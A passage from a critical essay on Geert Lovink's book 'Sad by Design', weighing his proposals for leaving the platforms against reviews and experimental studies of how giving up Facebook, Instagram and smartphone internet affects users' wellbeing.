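Lovink also briefly discusses *Her*, the 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI. He is shocked by the "introverted conformity" he associates with mass uptake of AI friendships. He says the characters are no more absent-minded than today's social media users, but live in an artificial inner world that shields them from contact with the outside. He does not connect this with his bet on boredom, but it is a further difficulty for that bet, since people this contented would have little reason to look for anything else.

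Bored users would also need an alternative to move to. Lovink starts from "data prevention", a term from a recent manifesto. According to the manifesto, protecting privacy through regulation is not enough, and companies should be stopped from producing and capturing the data in the first place. He also cites the Dutch critic Tijmen Schep, whose programme includes making data gathering a crime. Lovink would like users to apply data prevention collectively, without waiting for the companies. But Schep's proposal needs a legislature to pass the law and courts to enforce it, and Lovink later gave up on both.

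In chapter 5 Lovink discusses the stack, the engineers' term for the layers of technology that a service needs, from cables and data centres up to the app on the screen. He reports that activist hackers distinguish between a private stack for consumers, a state stack for subjects and a public stack, which citizens own and run with open technology. He calls for "stacktivism", in which activists work on all the layers together. This usefully corrects the idea that a better app would be enough, because a non-profit app still depends on whoever owns the servers and the phone's operating system.

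The last chapter is about the commons. Lovink's examples of existing commons are free software, Wikipedia and Creative Commons licences, though he finds the licences too dependent on lawyers. He wants an infrastructure that people can take for granted, with room for many factions and open disagreement. "Organised networks", an idea he developed with the Australian media theorist Ned Rossiter, would build it. These groups would have stronger ties than Facebook friends do, and would start with small experiments before scaling up.

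This programme is thin, because Lovink does not say who would pay for the servers, how members would make decisions or how small groups that value their independence could serve millions of people. He acknowledged these gaps when he told Tombaz that any alternative would have to face the questions of money and democratic decision-making. In 2025 he proposed running communication channels like public libraries or cooperatives, with "no role for the state". Cooperatives can live on their members' contributions, but public libraries mostly depend on public money, so the library model conflicts with his wish to exclude the state. He is more concrete about tools. The book mentions Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers, and Loomio, software for making decisions in groups. By 2025 he could recommend a list of tools, including the messaging app Signal, and he apologised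 for "the lost decade" it had taken.

### From exodus to collapse

In 2019 Lovink told Tombaz that a "massive exodus" had to come first, followed by the dismantling of Facebook's and Google's infrastructure. The titles of his later books grew darker, from *Stuck on the Platform* and *Extinction Internet* (both 2022) to *Platform Brutality* (2025). In the interview with Sudewo, he still thinks people are most likely to achieve change by abandoning the platforms together, but he calls the movement for public infrastructure "fragmented and tiny". He expects the way out to come through wars, environmental catastrophes and another pandemic, and asks whether collapse is the only option left.

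Lovink compares the situation with the "social question" of the nineteenth century, the poverty and unrest that came with industrialisation. He says wars, revolutions and repression came before the welfare-state compromise, and he doubts that a similar "media welfare" will follow this time. If he is right, his readers can't organise much, since they can't plan upheavals on that scale and have no reason to want them.

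His practical advice in the same interview is more modest and rather better. *Platform Brutality* includes an essay on loneliness, and he tells Sudewo that starting by deleting one's accounts is useless because "social isolation is the worst". He advises people to find others first, form a group, give it a name and a logo, and attract more members with memes. This reverses his advice to Tombaz, which put leaving the platforms before forming a group. It also allows for the network effect, since people who leave with their friends have less to lose. But in the same conversation he tells activists not to use the platforms at all, and he does not explain where else enough people would see the memes.

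## What critics and studies say about the claims

The best-known people who praised *Sad by Design* did so in endorsements that the Institute of Network Cultures printed when it announced the book. The sociologist Eva Illouz called it a "scathing indictment", the philosopher Bernard Stiegler a "searing criticism of platform nihilism", and the media scholar Donatella Della Ratta a "wake-up call". Della Ratta had commented on the manuscript and has her own book in the same Pluto series. Publishers use such endorsements to sell books, and these ones offer little evidence about whether apps make people sad.

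### The reviews

Few scholars reviewed the book independently. Three of the reviews come from the National University of Mar del Plata in Argentina, two of them by sociology students, so the reviews do not establish a critical consensus.

*Geert Lovink* (2020), a review of the German edition in the journal *Communicatio Socialis*, is the most severe. The reviewer accepts that trolling, hate speech and cyberbullying exist and do harm, but compares the book to an excursion into a gloomy parallel universe. The reviewer says that if everything in it were true, it might be one of the most important books in media research, because humanity would be falling into an abyss. The reviewer doubts this because Lovink ignores peer-reviewed studies of media use and its effects, some of which contradict his pessimism. He also says little about participation or wellbeing. The criticism of his evidence is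 fair, since he calls it "overwhelming" but then quotes an answer from Quora.

Francischini (2020), in *Geert Lovink. Tristes por diseño*, calls Lovink's position totalising. In her reading, he treats all users as equally numbed by the platforms and mentions only one difference between them, unequal access to the technology. She also finds that his proposals never become concrete. But she agrees with him that, outside intellectual circles, theory and criticism no longer move people to act. She would like internet researchers to study particular situations.

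The two students were more approving, and both made Lovink's claim stronger than he does. They took the title more literally than Lovink does when challenged. Canillo (2020), in *Critica del libro Tristes por diseño*, writes that sadness and anxiety are part of the design, although Lovink calls sadness an unexpected side effect in one of his notes. Fernández (2020), in *Reseña de "Tristes por Diseño"*, describes the result as exhaustion and anguish, which is much more severe than a passing dip in mood.

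Numerico (2019), interviewing Lovink for the Italian newspaper *il manifesto*, found him rather pessimistic and asked whether he had changed his mind about digital technology. In the podcast interview *Geert Lovink, "Sad by Design"*, d'Alancaisez asks why capital would want people to be depressed and desperate when exuberance is what moves money. Lovink's distinction between sadness and depression suggests an answer, since someone who feels briefly low might open the app again, while someone seriously depressed may be a poor customer.

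### Life without Facebook or Instagram

None of these critics measured anyone's mood. Economists and psychologists have, and their results bear on Lovink's claims, although they were studying their own questions and did not address him.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested whether Facebook lowers people's mood by paying some users to give it up for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They recruited 2,743 users through advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject, and asked each how much money they would want for deactivating their account. They randomly divided the 61 per cent who would accept less than $102 into a group that was paid to leave and a group that could carry on using Facebook. More than 90 per cent of the paid group kept to the agreement. The paid group gained an average of an hour a day,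 and reported spending more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone.

At the end, an index of wellbeing was 0.09 standard deviations higher among those who had left. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move someone in the middle of a hundred people, ranked by wellbeing, past three or four others. Allcott and colleagues put this at 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of therapy, group training and self-help programmes.

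The researchers also texted participants every day to ask about happiness, loneliness and the emotion they felt most. Of the study's measures, this one comes closest to capturing the passing moods Lovink describes. People who had left Facebook gave slightly more positive answers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This counts slightly against Lovink's argument, although one message a day could easily miss a dip in mood that lasts only a few minutes after someone closes an app.

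An older experiment that Allcott and colleagues cite gives Lovink more support. Christina Sagioglou and Tobias Greitemeyer found in 2014 that people expected to feel better after 20 minutes on Facebook but felt worse. Lovink describes much the same drop in mood at the end of a session. But he also says that users know very well what they are doing, while these participants misjudged how the session would affect them.

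*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, conducted before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on their platform. The researchers offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivation. Meta researchers took part, but the outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and text.

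Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Their combined score improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result is less certain. Testing many outcomes tends to produce some effects by chance, and after the researchers corrected for the 61 they tested, the Instagram result missed the threshold they had set in advance.

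These effects are small. By comparison, the average psychological intervention improves people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, and Republicans in the sample scored 0.48 higher than otherwise similar Democrats. If sadness were the default state of "the online billions" and the apps caused it, one would expect people to feel much better after more than a month away from one of them.

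Lovink could fairly reply that these people had not left social media. Those who stopped using Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and those who stopped using Instagram spent all of it there. They could also keep using WhatsApp and Messenger, so they still saw the blue ticks. The experiment compares one app with whatever people used in its place, and in Lovink's view the other apps make them sad too. In the 2018 experiment, people said they spent more of the time offline, and the gain was somewhat larger. This fits his view, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for this to prove it.

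The average improvement after leaving Facebook also seems to come mainly from people over 35, and the improvement after leaving Instagram from women under 25. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so other studies would need to confirm them. If the differences hold up, they support Francischini's objection, because Lovink's "we" would include people whom the apps affect quite differently.

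### The dispute over teenagers and screens

In a note, Lovink cites the psychologist Jean Twenge's observation about screen time and unhappy teenagers, which she based on large American surveys. Twenge also linked the spread of smartphones to the rise in teenage depression after 2012.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski challenged this in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), which used three surveys of 355,358 young people in total in the United States and Britain. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways, for instance by choosing different questions to represent wellbeing, and may get different results. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran a very large number of these analyses and looked at the full range of results. More technology use went with lower wellbeing, but it accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the differences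 in wellbeing between young people, a link similar in size to the one between eating potatoes and wellbeing.

Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* (2020) that such averages lump television together with social media and girls together with boys. They found a much stronger link among girls who used social media heavily.

This is a reasonable objection to the average, but neither side could establish cause and effect from these surveys. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones because they are unhappy. Allcott and colleagues found that the usual survey methods would have shown a much larger effect of Facebook than their 2018 experiment did. In the 2020 experiment, such methods were wrong in unpredictable directions. Twenge's observation therefore gives Lovink little support. Orben and Przybylski don't refute him either, since they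 studied general wellbeing rather than how people feel in the minutes after a session.

### Likes, feeds and ticks

People who deactivate an account lose all its features at once, so these experiments cannot show which feature lowers their mood. This makes them limited evidence for or against Lovink's claim that platforms cause sadness by design.

The best support for Lovink's account of ranking comes from an experiment by Hae Yeon Lee and colleagues, *Getting Fewer "Likes" Than Others on Social Media Elicits Emotional Distress Among Victimized Adolescents* (2020). American teenagers took part in what they believed was an online exchange with others their age, but the researchers had decided at random who would receive many likes and who few. Those with few likes felt more rejected and had more negative feelings and thoughts about themselves. Teenagers whose peers had bullied them were especially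 vulnerable. Both groups had done the same thing on the same screen, so the difference in their feelings came from the ranking and not from exhaustion. But the exchange was short and artificial, and the experiment cannot show how long the feeling lasts or whether it makes anyone return to a platform.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used Facebook's gradual rollout to American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to compare students who already had access with students who did not yet have it. Students' mental health worsened when Facebook arrived, and the researchers attributed this mainly to unfavourable comparisons with other students. Facebook had no news feed at the time. If profiles and lists of friends were enough to prompt these comparisons, changing how a feed ranks posts would leave part of the problem in place. However, Allcott and colleagues caution that Facebook has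 changed so much since then that its effects may be quite different today.

In another experiment from the 2020 election project, published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. That supports Lovink's premise that ranking holds people's attention, but the researchers studied political attitudes and did not test whether the ranked feed made people sadder.

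None of these experiments deals with streaks or read receipts. Lovink's claims about these features still depend on what users say and, for streaks, on the American lawsuits.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Lovink thinks people cannot solve the problem by leaving one at a time. An experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), comes close to testing this argument, though they did not design it to. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, and arranged the questions to give students a reason to answer honestly.

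Students first said how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their own accounts while everyone else stayed. On average, users wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the apps make their users better off. The researchers then asked the students to suppose that others at their university were deactivating their accounts too. Finally, they asked how much the students would value having everyone taking part leave, themselves included. On average, users were willing to pay $28 for this to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram.

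Because of the network effect, students who all leave together have much less to miss than a student who leaves alone. Bursztyn and colleagues call it a collective trap when people use a product because others do, although many of them would prefer that nobody used it.

This is stronger evidence for the collective side of Lovink's argument than anything in his book. It also helps separate his two explanations of why people stay, since the students' answers suggest that other students' presence matters more than habit or ideology. But the students were pricing four weeks away from the apps, not leaving for good, and they may have wanted the apps gone for reasons other than sadness, such as wasted time. The averages also include students who would have liked to keep the apps.

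Quitting on one's own is not quite as futile as Lovink says. About 80 per cent of the people Allcott and colleagues paid to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 said it had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, they reported using the Facebook app 22 per cent less than the comparison group. They also wanted up to 14 per cent less money to stay away another four weeks, so some of their attachment seems to have been habit. But only 5 per cent still had deactivated accounts nine weeks after the experiment, which fits what Lovink says about people drifting back.

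A more drastic break seems to do more for people's mood. Noah Castelo, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues (2025) had 467 volunteers block the internet on their smartphones for two weeks, though they could still call, text and go online on a computer. Their mental health, wellbeing and attention improved, and the gains were considerably larger than those from giving up Facebook or Instagram alone. The results call for some caution because the volunteers probably hoped to feel better, and many did not keep the block on for the full two weeks. Lovink may still be right that such breaks don't threaten the companies, but he underestimates how much they can help the people who take them.

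These experiments all affected only individuals or limited groups. Allcott and colleagues note that the effects could differ if many users left at once. Someone who deactivates Instagram while others stay may feel better without a ranking to worry about but worse for being left out, and the small average gain may be the net effect. If so, the experiments underestimate how much people would gain by leaving together. But a mass departure would also cut off contacts that people value, so the gain might just as well be smaller.

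### Whether the thesis can be tested

These figures may not count against Lovink's claims, because the mood he describes is so brief and mild that a questionnaire designed to detect depression might well miss it. He also wants researchers to turn from statistics to the "incomputable impacts" of social media.

Lovink wrote of "uncomputable impacts" in a September 2016 essay that he later reworked for the book. He was criticising big-data research, not defending himself against experiments, and the first of the Facebook experiments by Allcott and colleagues came two years later. He doesn't make the argument about depression questionnaires himself, though it follows from his definition. That argument would help him only up to a point, because Allcott and colleagues also asked people how happy they felt, a question that doesn't depend on their being ill.

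Lovink cannot consistently place sadness beyond measurement, because he writes in his chapter on sadness that it is important "to locate it empirically" and promises to investigate the specific conditions in which it arises. These are claims about causes, so experiments can count against them if testimonies from users can support them.

Other remarks in the same chapter do make the thesis hard to test. "Sadness is a container," Lovink writes, and any situation can potentially qualify as sad. He adds that everyone is sad in their own way, and that people can feel low even when the phone is out of reach. This may all be true, but if every situation can count as sad, no observation could show that an app had failed to make someone sad, and the thesis becomes too broad to be a specific claim about apps.

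Lovink's narrower claim, that people feel low for a short while after using an app, can be tested. Researchers could ask people how they feel just before and just after using an app, and could hide like counts or switch off read receipts for some of them at random. If people's mood did not fall, or fell just as much without these features, Lovink would be wrong about the design. Researchers could also record how soon people come back. If they came back no sooner after a low moment than after a cheerful one, the companies would gain nothing from the sadness, even if their apps caused it.
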